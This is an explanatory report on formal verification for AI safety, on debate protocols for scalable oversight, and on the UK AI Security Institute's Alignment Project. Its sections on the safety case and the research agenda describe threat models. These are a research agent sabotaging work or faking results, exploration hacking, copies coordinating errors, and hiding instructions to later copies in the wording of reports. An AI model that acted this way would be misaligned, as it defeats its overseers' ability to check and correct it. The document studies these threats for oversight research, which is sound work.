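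In the disturbance example, the chance of an upward step was exactly 50%. Engineers will rarely know the exact chance, and might know only that it lies between 40% and 60% and may change from one step to the next. The x² certificate still holds, because even at 60% the average factor is 0.6 × 1.44 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.928, which is below 1. The x³ certificate fails because its factor rises to about 1.06. The engineers can therefore still guarantee a risk below 10⁻⁴, but not below 10⁻⁶.

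Mathematicians call this imprecise probability. It uses a set of distributions instead of a single one, as the guaranteed safe AI framework does. Dalrymple suggested such sets as a starting point for the new language.

Difficulties appear when people combine models. Suppose a town loses power only if both of its power lines are down. A random fault takes out one line, with a 50% chance for each, and a saboteur cuts one line. The risk of a blackout is 50% if the saboteur has to choose before the fault happens, but 100% if the saboteur can see the fault first. Both versions contain the same random fault and the same choice, so a list of components can't distinguish them. The language has to record what each choice can depend on, and keep track of it when the model becomes part of a larger one.

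Staton's project, the largest of the three Oxford awards, approached imprecise probability through category theory. The University of Oxford's *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI* describes this field as a theoretical counterpart to probabilistic programming, in which scientists write statistical models as computer programs in languages such as Stan and Pyro. The project was to cover systems that change over time under random influences, and to develop version control that tracks the meaning of a model. Ordinary version control compares lines of text, so it can show that someone edited an equation but not whether an existing safety bound still holds.

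### Neural networks as certificates

Researchers can train a neural network to serve as the certificate instead of looking for one among polynomials. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) did this for computer hardware in *Neural Model Checking*, with partial support from ARIA. Model checking establishes whether every possible run of a system satisfies a specification. Chip designers rely on it because they cannot correct a circuit after manufacture, but even a small module can take days to check.

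One of their examples is a controller that repeatedly fills and empties a buffer holding up to seven packets of data. The specification requires the buffer to become full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. No test can confirm this, because a test ends after finitely many steps.

To prove the first half, the researchers look for a function that assigns a whole number to each state of the circuit and falls at every step where the buffer is not full. In the example, the number is one more than the number of steps until the buffer is next full. It goes from 8 to 1 as the buffer fills, and starts again from 14 once the buffer begins to empty. If the buffer never became full again after some point, the number would have to fall forever, which is impossible for a whole number that cannot go below zero. The researchers use a second function in the same way to prove that the buffer keeps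 becoming empty.

Finding such functions by hand is laborious, so Giacobbe and colleagues train a network to produce the numbers:

1. They simulate the circuit from random starting states and record each step.
2. They train a small network until its output falls wherever it should in all the recorded steps.
3. They round the network's weights so that it uses only whole-number arithmetic, as the circuit does.
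4. They use a solver, a program for deciding logical formulas, to look for any possible step that breaks the rule. If it finds one, they add that step to the training data and train again. If it proves that there is none, the specification holds for every run.

The proof holds even though the training data were random or incomplete, because the last stage covers all possible steps. The first attempt was nearly always good enough, and only four tasks needed retraining.

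The researchers compared their prototype with two leading academic tools, ABC and nuXmv, and two commercial ones. They used 194 tasks made from ten hardware designs in various sizes, with a limit of five hours per task.

| Tool | Tasks completed, of 194 |
|---|---|
| Neural certificates | 180 (93%) |
| Leading commercial tool | 156 (80%) |
| nuXmv | 117 (60%) |
| ABC | 57 (29%) |
| Second commercial tool | 0 |

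The first prototype was faster than both mature academic tools on 67% of the tasks, and at least ten times faster on 34%. In under eight minutes per task, it completed as many tasks as nuXmv did in five hours.

On a controller for a computer display, the prototype's standard network failed all ten tasks because training got stuck, although a different architecture solved nine of them. On a simple data transmitter, the prototype took up to a few minutes, while the other tools that worked took at most a couple of seconds. The benchmarks were small, common designs such as timers and counters, and Giacobbe and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other workloads.

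Checking also took longer than training on 97% of the tasks, while training took less than a minute on 70% of them. For the largest version of a temperature-sensor controller, training took two minutes and the whole procedure took more than three and a half hours. The leading commercial tool needed 13 minutes. Checking a certificate can therefore be slow, though it may still be much easier than finding a proof from nothing.

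The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of eight and five neurons. For a circuit with five registers, that comes to a few hundred parameters, compared with the 100 million Dalrymple wanted the language to handle. The researchers used the networks to prove properties of ordinary circuits, which is much easier than proving something about a large network that controls a machine. Circuits also avoid most of the problems with world models, because the design file already describes exactly what the manufacturer is supposed to build.

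### Certifying a system from its parts

Systems quickly become too large for these methods to check in one piece. Twenty components with ten states each have 10²⁰ combined states, but engineers would have to check only 200 if they could examine each component separately. Separating them is difficult because each component depends on what the others do.

A standard solution is assume-guarantee reasoning. For each component, engineers state what they assume about its inputs and what they guarantee about its outputs. For example, suppose a component halves its state at each step and then adds its input. If the input always lies between −1 and 1 and the state starts between −2 and 2, the state stays in that range, because half of 2, plus 1, is 2. A second component follows the same rule, with the first component's state as its input. If that input stays between −2 and 2, a state that starts between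 −4 and 4 stays there. To certify the pair, the engineers check only that the first component's guarantee implies the second's assumption. It does here, but if they could guarantee only a range of −3 to 3 for the first component, the check would fail, even though each component had a valid certificate.

In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026), Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers give one general account of assume-guarantee reasoning for many kinds of system, including ordinary machines, machines with random behaviour and systems of differential equations. Each led an ARIA theory project, and the paper credits both grants.

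Capucci and Myers start by observing that a component and its certificate have almost the same form. A component has one function that updates the state using an input, and another that produces an output from the state. A certificate has two matching implications. If the state is safe and the input satisfies the assumption, the next state is safe; and if the state is safe, the output satisfies the guarantee. The wiring between components fits the same pattern. Capucci and Myers can therefore use one operation from category theory to connect both the components and their certificates, and connecting the certificates automatically produces a certificate for the whole system.

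This also works for loops, where two components take each other's outputs as inputs. Each guarantee relies on the other, but the argument isn't circular, because an output in these systems depends only on the present state. If both components are safe now, both outputs are acceptable now, so both components will be safe at the next step, and so on by induction.

For differential equations, Capucci and Myers apply the method to Lyapunov functions, the counterpart of supermartingales for systems without randomness. A Lyapunov function falls as a system settles, as a pendulum's energy falls through friction, and so proves that the system is stable. Their version allows for outside disturbances, which always affect a component in a larger network. Another rule lets engineers certify a simplified model and transfer the certificate to a detailed one, as long as the simplified model reproduces the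 relevant behaviour.

The theory sets no limit on the number of components, but nobody has measured a practical limit, because the paper contains no software and Capucci and Myers leave practical tools to future work. Engineers already use assume-guarantee reasoning without category theory, and with the new framework they would still have to choose assumptions and guarantees that fit together. The framework would mainly benefit a common modelling language, since a single proof would cover many kinds of component. Capucci and Myers also thank members of three other funded projects for discussions, which suggests that the 22 teams were working together as Dalrymple had hoped.

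### Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic project

Most of the theory projects came from established fields such as programming languages, control and formal verification, but Kosoy's project, at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience, was in agent foundations. With David Manheim, Alexander Appel and Gergely Szucs, she set out to develop a mathematical foundation for the safety of AI systems, particularly ones that might equal or surpass human intelligence. According to Will Petillo, who interviewed Kosoy about this agenda, one reason for such work is that questions such as whether an agent with goals will seek power by default are easy to discuss in everyday language but cannot be settled until someone makes them precise.

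One of the two topics Dalrymple listed for the project was infra-Bayesian regret bounds. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world, but the real world is usually too complicated for any of those descriptions to be right. An infra-Bayesian agent can use incomplete descriptions, each a set of probability distributions, and plans for the worst case in the set. Regret is the reward an agent loses because it has to learn how the world works. A bound on regret would show that the agent eventually does nearly as well as if it had known the correct incomplete description from the start.

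The other topic was ambiguous online learning, the subject of a June 2025 paper. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, uses the example of predicting a car's motion without assuming anything about the driver. Physics limits how far the car can accelerate in the next second, but doesn't determine whether the driver will press the pedal. The learner therefore predicts a set of outcomes. If α is the predicted set, y is what happens and h*(x) is the set of outcomes that are truly possible after history x, the prediction is correct when

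y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x)

The set must include what happens and exclude anything impossible. A learner that predicts only "the car stays still" makes a mistake if the car moves. One that allows for the car jumping a kilometre makes a mistake even if the car stays still. The second kind of mistake is harder to learn from because nothing the learner observes reveals it.

A learner can make far more mistakes when a situation allows more than one outcome. In one example, there are 1,000 rooms. The light in exactly one of them is always on, and every other light may be on or off. At each turn the learner visits a room and predicts the possible states of its light. In the worst case, even the best learner makes 999 mistakes. In the classical problem, where each situation has a single right answer, a learner choosing among 1,000 hypotheses can keep its mistakes below ten.

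Kosoy's main theorem covers all problems of this type with finitely many possible outcomes. Over N predictions, the smallest worst-case number of mistakes a learner can achieve either stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly like √N, or grows in proportion to N. With √N growth, a learner would make about a thousand mistakes in a million predictions (up to constant and logarithmic factors), so the error rate tends to zero. In the third case, the learner never becomes reliable. The classical theory has only the first and third cases.

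This is relevant to the gatekeeper because a cautious world model also has to limit what can happen without predicting exactly what people will do. But the theorem assumes that the true rule is among the learner's hypotheses and that each outcome is simply possible or impossible, without probabilities. It is about the number of mistakes, and does not show that a practical computer could run the best learner on a realistic problem. The work includes no neural networks or experiments.

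Kosoy's project was only one of the 22, so the theory call did not return much money to agent foundations. Dalrymple's programme now lists Kosoy's project and six others as closed, while 15 remain active. Their contracts may simply have ended, since the first phase was due to finish in September 2025, but the programme has no other project devoted to learning theory.

### Early studies of applications

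ARIA also paid for research on where people might use a gatekeeper. Dalrymple invited proposals for particular industries, such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The teams were to find out what organisations in each sector needed and turn those needs into simplified test problems before anyone built a working product.

Such studies could show whether a telecoms company or a grid operator would want a certified system, and which failures the specification should rule out. They could not test the gatekeeper, because the language, software and AI assistants it required did not yet exist. ARIA later repurposed this part of the programme when it turned to a toolkit for verified software.

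## The complexity theory behind the UK AI Security Institute's alignment work

ARIA's gatekeeper relies on a small program that can check a proof from any source. But that program needs a formal specification, and most tasks people give to AI systems have none. Nobody can specify in logic what makes a legal contract sound, so someone with the right knowledge has to read it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses such a contract as its main example. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but paying experts to read every long draft would make training far too expensive.

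The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) turned to complexity theory, the study of what people or machines can compute or check with limited resources such as time and memory, for its alignment work. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist until he moved to Resolution, had been working on applying complexity theory to alignment since 2018, first at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind. AISI also wanted specialists who had never worked on AI safety. Its *Our priority research areas*, written for applicants to its grants programme, sorts open problems by academic discipline so that a complexity theorist can go straight to the relevant ones.

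### Checking an untrusted prover

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim (completeness), but any prover will very probably fail to convince it of a false one (soundness).

For example, a colour-blind verifier can check a prover's claim that two balls differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The prover then says whether the verifier swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover is right every time. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and has less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

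How far this can go depends on the kind of question. Theorists treat a computation as feasible if it takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Three classes of yes-or-no question matter here.

| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Questions an algorithm can answer in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
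| NP | Questions where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Does this giant sudoku have a solution? |
| PSPACE | Questions an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win at Go within a set number of moves? |

*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, recounts Adi Shamir's 1992 proof that interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier cover exactly the problems in PSPACE. A verifier who could never work out perfect play in Go could therefore still check a prover's claim about which player wins.

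Shamir's method requires the exact code of the computation. It turns each step into an algebraic formula and evaluates the formula at points that are not real inputs, such as a yes-or-no variable equal to 7. If a step is "ask a lawyer whether this clause is fair", it has no formula. Theorists call such a step an oracle, a black box that answers questions. A result relativises if it still holds when everyone can consult an oracle, but Shamir's result does not relativise. The institute's alignment team said that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Debate meets this condition by adding a second prover, who argues against the first.

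### Debate with unlimited computing power

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements before a judge. The game is zero-sum, so each debater chooses the line of attack that would hurt the opponent most, and the judge does not need to see every possible argument.

Their theorem replaces the human judge with any polynomial-time algorithm H. Alice wins on question q if

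there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

where Alice chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, and Bob chooses the rest. With no statements at all, the judge can answer questions in P. If Alice makes one statement, the judge can check her answer to any question in NP. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE.

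One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims 169. She has to say how many are in each half, and her figures must add up to 169, so she might give 95 below 500 (correct) and 74 above (one too many). Bob disputes the upper half, Alice splits that half in turn, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some additions and test whether one number is prime. For numbers of up to 100 digits, the debate would take only about 330 rounds.

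But Bob has to know which half is wrong each time. For 100-digit numbers, the best counting method Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10⁵⁰ steps, which no computer could finish. Their theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, and they call the link to real AI systems an analogy. In practice, the proposal relies on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they accept that only experiments can settle whether this is true in a given setting.

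One small experiment used images of handwritten digits and a classifier that saw only a few pixels. When two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could not lie about the evidence, because every pixel they revealed came from the image.

### Debaters with limited computing power

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power. It is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the work takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to win, even against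 an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the work is.

Human judges disagree, so another theorem treats each judgement as a probability. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out as badly flawed. She predicts that 75% of human raters would agree. If Bob challenges her, raters look at that study, and she wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

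The theorem requires that small errors in these predictions do not add up to a large one. If every predicted probability is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of a "yes" at the end must not shift by more than K points, for some fixed K. The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with the length of the work. But with the figures in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. A more careful analysis could probably greatly reduce that number.

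The larger drawback is that Alice has to write out an argument that a patient person could check in full. For a big software change, she would have to explain why every piece of code works before Bob raised any objection. Some correct answers may have no such explanation, for example when a model has learned from millions of cases to recognise a promising experiment. The 2018 game avoided this requirement by expanding only the disputed part of the argument, but Beth Barnes showed in 2020 that this approach has a serious flaw.

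### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime because no number from 2 to 92 divides it. (That range is enough, since two factors above 92 would multiply to more than 8,633.) She has split her claim into 91 subclaims, one for each possible divisor. Only the subclaim about 89 is false, because 8,633 = 89 × 97.

The judge has time for a single division. Choosing at random, the judge would have a 1 in 91 chance of finding the false subclaim. In a debate, Bob points to 89, the judge divides, and Alice loses. The judge would still need only one division if there were a million subclaims, as long as Bob could find the false one.

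Now suppose the number has 617 digits and is the product of two large random primes. Alice divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly learn from a standard test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, and no published method can find one in a feasible time on an ordinary computer. Bob therefore knows that one of the 100 subclaims is false, but not which one. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true one, and even if he guesses right, he faces another 100 ranges, so Alice wins with a false claim.

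If the judge instead ruled for Bob whenever he insisted that there was a flaw somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat Alice even when her number was prime. In this example Bob could ask the judge to run the primality test, but most arguments have no such shortcut.

In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can find the false one. The problem appeared in debates between people before anyone had a theory of it. It contradicts the central claim of "AI safety via debate" (2018), that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because here the lie is easy to tell and practically impossible to refute.

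### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the false subclaim to just estimating how likely each subclaim is to be true.

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
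3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false among the subclaims. Alice earns a reward if these new probabilities show that his earlier estimate was off in the direction she named, and the reward is larger if the error was larger.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with Bob's estimate for it. In the last round a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

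In the 617-digit example, Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one of the 100 subclaims is false and each is equally likely to be false, so each has a 99% chance of being true. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she earns almost nothing. Whichever range she picks, Bob's estimate is probably off by only one percentage point, and if she obfuscates again in the next round, it will be off by about a hundredth of a point.

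But Bob could give the same answers when the number really is prime. His estimate for the main claim would be as wrong as possible, though each of his subclaim estimates would be off by only one point, so an honest Alice would also earn very little. The protocol can't distinguish these cases, so it rejects both arguments.

Alice therefore needs an argument that is less sensitive to errors in each part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. An argument that needs all 100 of its subclaims has ρ = 100. Suppose instead that a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. The conclusion would be overturned only if a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, were wrong. This argument has ρ = 4, however many studies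 there are.

With d levels of subclaims, Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does, if she is honest, her argument is stable and she can answer its subclaims. If she gives the right answer only a fraction a of the time, Bob can limit her average reward to about a/ρ^(d+1) with a suitable strategy, so she does best by being right. Instability prevents some true claims from winning, but it never helps a false claim win.

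This Bob can need far more computing power than Alice, by a multiple that includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is about a billion for q = 10 and far too large to be practical for 99 studies in one step. The proof shows only that such a Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him requires the true answers at every stage, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find him some other way.

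The main theorem was also wrong when it first appeared in June 2025. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired the theorem and are co-authors of the corrected version of July 2026. By contrast, the 2023 theorem on uncertain human judgements has a version that its authors checked in Lean.

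### A better protocol and a limit on all of them

Three months later, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Coefficient Giving funded part of the work through a grant to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and a majority is enough. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a 26% chance of catching a lie. With 16 independent picks, his chance is above 99%. But if Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single false one would change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. He can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses immediately.

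For other kinds of argument, Bob solves an optimisation problem to set how often he picks each subclaim. If Alice's answer is wrong, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim at each level, and so at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of reaching a false statement that a person can judge after d levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the chance is at least one in 1,024. About 4,700 debates, each with one human judgement, would catch the error with 99% probability. If each claim has 99 subclaims, the full tree of arguments has about 9.5 billion endpoints.

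The guarantee is also stronger than in prover-estimator debate because it holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in complicated ways, so Li and colleagues expect training to be much less stable.

Their second theorem shows that if people can only answer questions, and nobody can inspect how they reach their answers, any protocol needs at least about ρᵈ judgements on such a problem. In the example, being right 99% of the time takes at least 1,004 judgements. With ρ = 100 it would take almost 10 billion, so no set of rules can make it practical to check long arguments in which every step matters and only people can check the steps. Mathematical proofs have this form, and for them Brown-Cohen and colleagues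 suggest having the debaters write the steps in Lean. Debate would then handle only the claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### Proofs without an opponent

Debate also requires two systems of equal ability and an incentive for one of them to be truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on these conditions. With support from the institute's Alignment Project, they looked for a method that needs only one system. Earlier work had shown that no such method can cover every computation that consults an oracle, which here represents human judgement. They therefore assume that the final answer stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong.

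For example, suppose a result rests on 10,000 judgements and survives errors in up to 1% of them. To change the result, the prover would have to falsify more than 100 judgements, and a random sample of 460 would include at least one of those with 99% probability. However, later questions may depend on earlier answers, and a prover could change its answers once it knew which ones the verifier would check. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues make the prover commit to a checksum of all its answers first. Li and colleagues observe that this kind of robustness is a special case of their own condition at each step, so removing the opponent does not make it possible to verify the delicate arguments that debate excludes.

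A related idea needs no human judgement. In *Models that prove their own correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum propose training a model to prove each answer to a fixed verifier through an interactive proof. Suppose someone asks for the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462. The model answers 21 and also supplies the numbers −3 and 7. The verifier confirms that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462, and that 1,071 × (−3) + 462 × 7 = 21. Any common divisor of 1,071 and 462 must also divide that sum, so none can be larger than 21.

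If a model is right 99% of the time, its user still can't tell which 1% of its answers are wrong. With a self-proving model, the verifier very probably rejects any wrong answer, whatever the question. The model may fail to prove some correct answers, so the quality of its training affects how useful it is, but not how reliably the verifier rejects wrong answers. The gatekeeper divides the work in the same way and has the same restriction. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that people have to design the verifier by hand, which they can do only for precisely defined tasks.

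### The institute's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument for a hypothetical system trained through debate. The example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and sends back a paper. The developer then resets the data centre.

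| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies | A theorem that efficient strategies exist, and measurements showing that more training gains little | Nothing shows that ordinary training finds these strategies |
| Debaters who play this way are nearly always correct | A theorem about the protocol, and trial debates that measure human error | Stability and systematic human error |
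| The error rate stays low in use | Continued debate training during deployment | Training must keep up with changes in the agent's work |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | Study of how sabotage could happen, and a calculation of likely errors | The agent might coordinate its errors |

The theorems support only part of the first two claims. They establish that good strategies exist and that the rules reward correct answers. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence for the claim that training finds these strategies. Their evidence is that computers can solve similar games quickly when someone can list every strategy in a table, which is impossible for a neural network. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that the theory of scalable oversight should focus first on learning.

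Training might also stop short of the best strategy because of exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, a debater could keep a good counterargument hidden from people by never using it. One proposed test is to hold one debater, Alice, fixed and train her opponent, Bob, further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she was probably playing as well as she could. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking and call this a major gap.

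Human judges also make mistakes. Random ones should average out over training, but the model would learn to exploit systematic ones. Developers can check people's judgements against known answers in mathematics, though people may make different mistakes on questions without known answers. In most debates the judge would be a model that imitates people, and it might misrepresent their judgements. Even a perfect judge sees only the last subclaim, so Alice could change the meaning of a word from one subclaim to the next without either looking wrong on its own.

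The last claim depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in one run. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million. If the agent can concentrate its errors in certain runs, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Buhl and colleagues rely on the resets to prevent this, but acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

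They conclude that current techniques can't support a strong case of this kind. Such a case would also apply only where a few mistakes are tolerable, which they think probably excludes the most dangerous systems. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that debaters can follow the rules truthfully and still disclose information through the transcript that they should not.

Some specialists in conventional safety engineering object to the whole approach. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases mostly justify a finished system, whereas industries with long experience of safety cases use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism is only partly fair to the debate sketch, which includes retraining during deployment and considers how sabotage could happen, but mostly takes the model's design as given.

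### Experiments with language models

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer before a weaker judge. Early ones used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debate helped the judge in several of these, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a further gain from training a model to win. But the gains mostly shrank or disappeared when the judge could see the same information as the debaters. Debate may have helped mainly because the debaters quoted the story to the judge. Researchers also often put consultancy at an artificial disadvantage by assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

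*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided both problems. It used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and showed the judge each problem in full. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic (the same model in a second role) could agree or disagree with the solution. The weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The table's last column shows how much debate changed the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

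| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

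The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces flawed work.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two critic-judge pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and judges checked much less for themselves once a critic had spoken. This explanation is tentative because the study included only five pairs.

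Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. The experiment therefore supports getting a second opinion more than it supports debate as the theorists describe it, which relies on many rounds of narrowing the dispute. But nobody had trained these models to debate, and a single objection may be enough for a programming problem that the judge can nearly solve alone.

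The difference in ability between debaters and judge also matters. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games by Engels and others. Debate did best for a given difference in strength, but oversight succeeded less often in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. Developers have already used something close to debate in training. Li and colleagues point to DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical model trained partly by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise that criticism.

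## The Alignment Project from its launch in 2025 to its grants in 2026

On 30 July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a fund that pays outside researchers to work on debate and many other alignment problems. It started with over £15 million. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits for experiments that most universities could not afford. Private investors would also buy stakes in companies that wanted to sell alignment tools.

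The British government shared the cost with a coalition of public bodies, companies and philanthropists. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences joined at the launch. ARIA also joined, and Nora Ammann, a technical specialist there, hoped the two British agencies could work together on mathematically rigorous assurances for advanced AI.

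The Alignment Project was a large fund by the standards of alignment research. Its £15 million was about $20 million, to be spent over more than one year. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy spent in 2024 on technical alignment and oversight, a narrower category than technical safety as a whole. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, however, had a budget four times the size of the fund.

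Seven advisers guide the fund. In statements on the UK AI Security Institute's website, Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs, and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln endorse the project for seeking provable guarantees. Lincoln argues that guarantees are the right tool when a solution has to survive optimisation pressure, since a capable system may find any gap in it. The other advisers include Yoshua Bengio, who is scientific director of ARIA's programme, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which does mostly experimental work.

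### The research agenda

The institute arranged its agenda roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that the institute deliberately chose areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, described bringing in more experts on complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification as a core theme in a post on a discussion site for Lean users (*UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, 2025). One early reader called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad" (*Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*). Officially, the institute had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025).

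The agenda begins with **information theory and cryptography**, which can help limit what an AI system hides in work that looks acceptable. Suppose an AI research assistant can word a report in 1,024 equally good ways. Its choice of wording can carry ten bits of hidden information, so 100 reports could carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of instructions to a later copy of the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* considers limiting such choices with a hash function, a cryptographic tool that turns any text into a number that looks random. If developers accepted only reports whose hash ended in ten particular bits, about one wording in 1,024 would pass. But a model could still recommend a harmful plan by rewording the recommendation until its hash passed, which would take about 1,000 attempts. To prevent this, researchers would need to apply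 the hash to the plan itself instead of its wording, and there is no obvious way to do that.

In **complexity theory**, the institute listed many open problems in debate. One was to let debaters attack each other's claims directly, as in the original 2018 game, without bringing back obfuscated arguments. The later protocol from Li and colleagues, in which one debater picks particular claims to challenge, seems to solve much of this problem. Other problems concern heuristic arguments, which are informal arguments about how a mathematical system behaves. The institute wants to make them precise enough for a machine to check.

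Suppose a disaster happens only if a model misreads an instruction and a monitoring program misses the mistake, and each failure happens once in 30,000 cases. If the two failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in 900 million, which no realistic number of tests could measure directly. If the same confusing wording causes both, the chance could be as high as one in 30,000. A useful theory of heuristic arguments would have to establish when people may assume independence.

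**Economic and game theory** deals with incentives. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT received a grant to study, among other things, "memory design". Operators can completely erase an AI system's memory, which they can't do with a human employee. An auditor could, for example, ask a model to explain a decision, erase its memory of the conversation and ask again. If the model had made up its first explanation, the second would be less likely to match. Bergemann and Morris also plan to model how a system's behaviour adapts to users' preferences over time, and how much capability people have to give up to gain safety.

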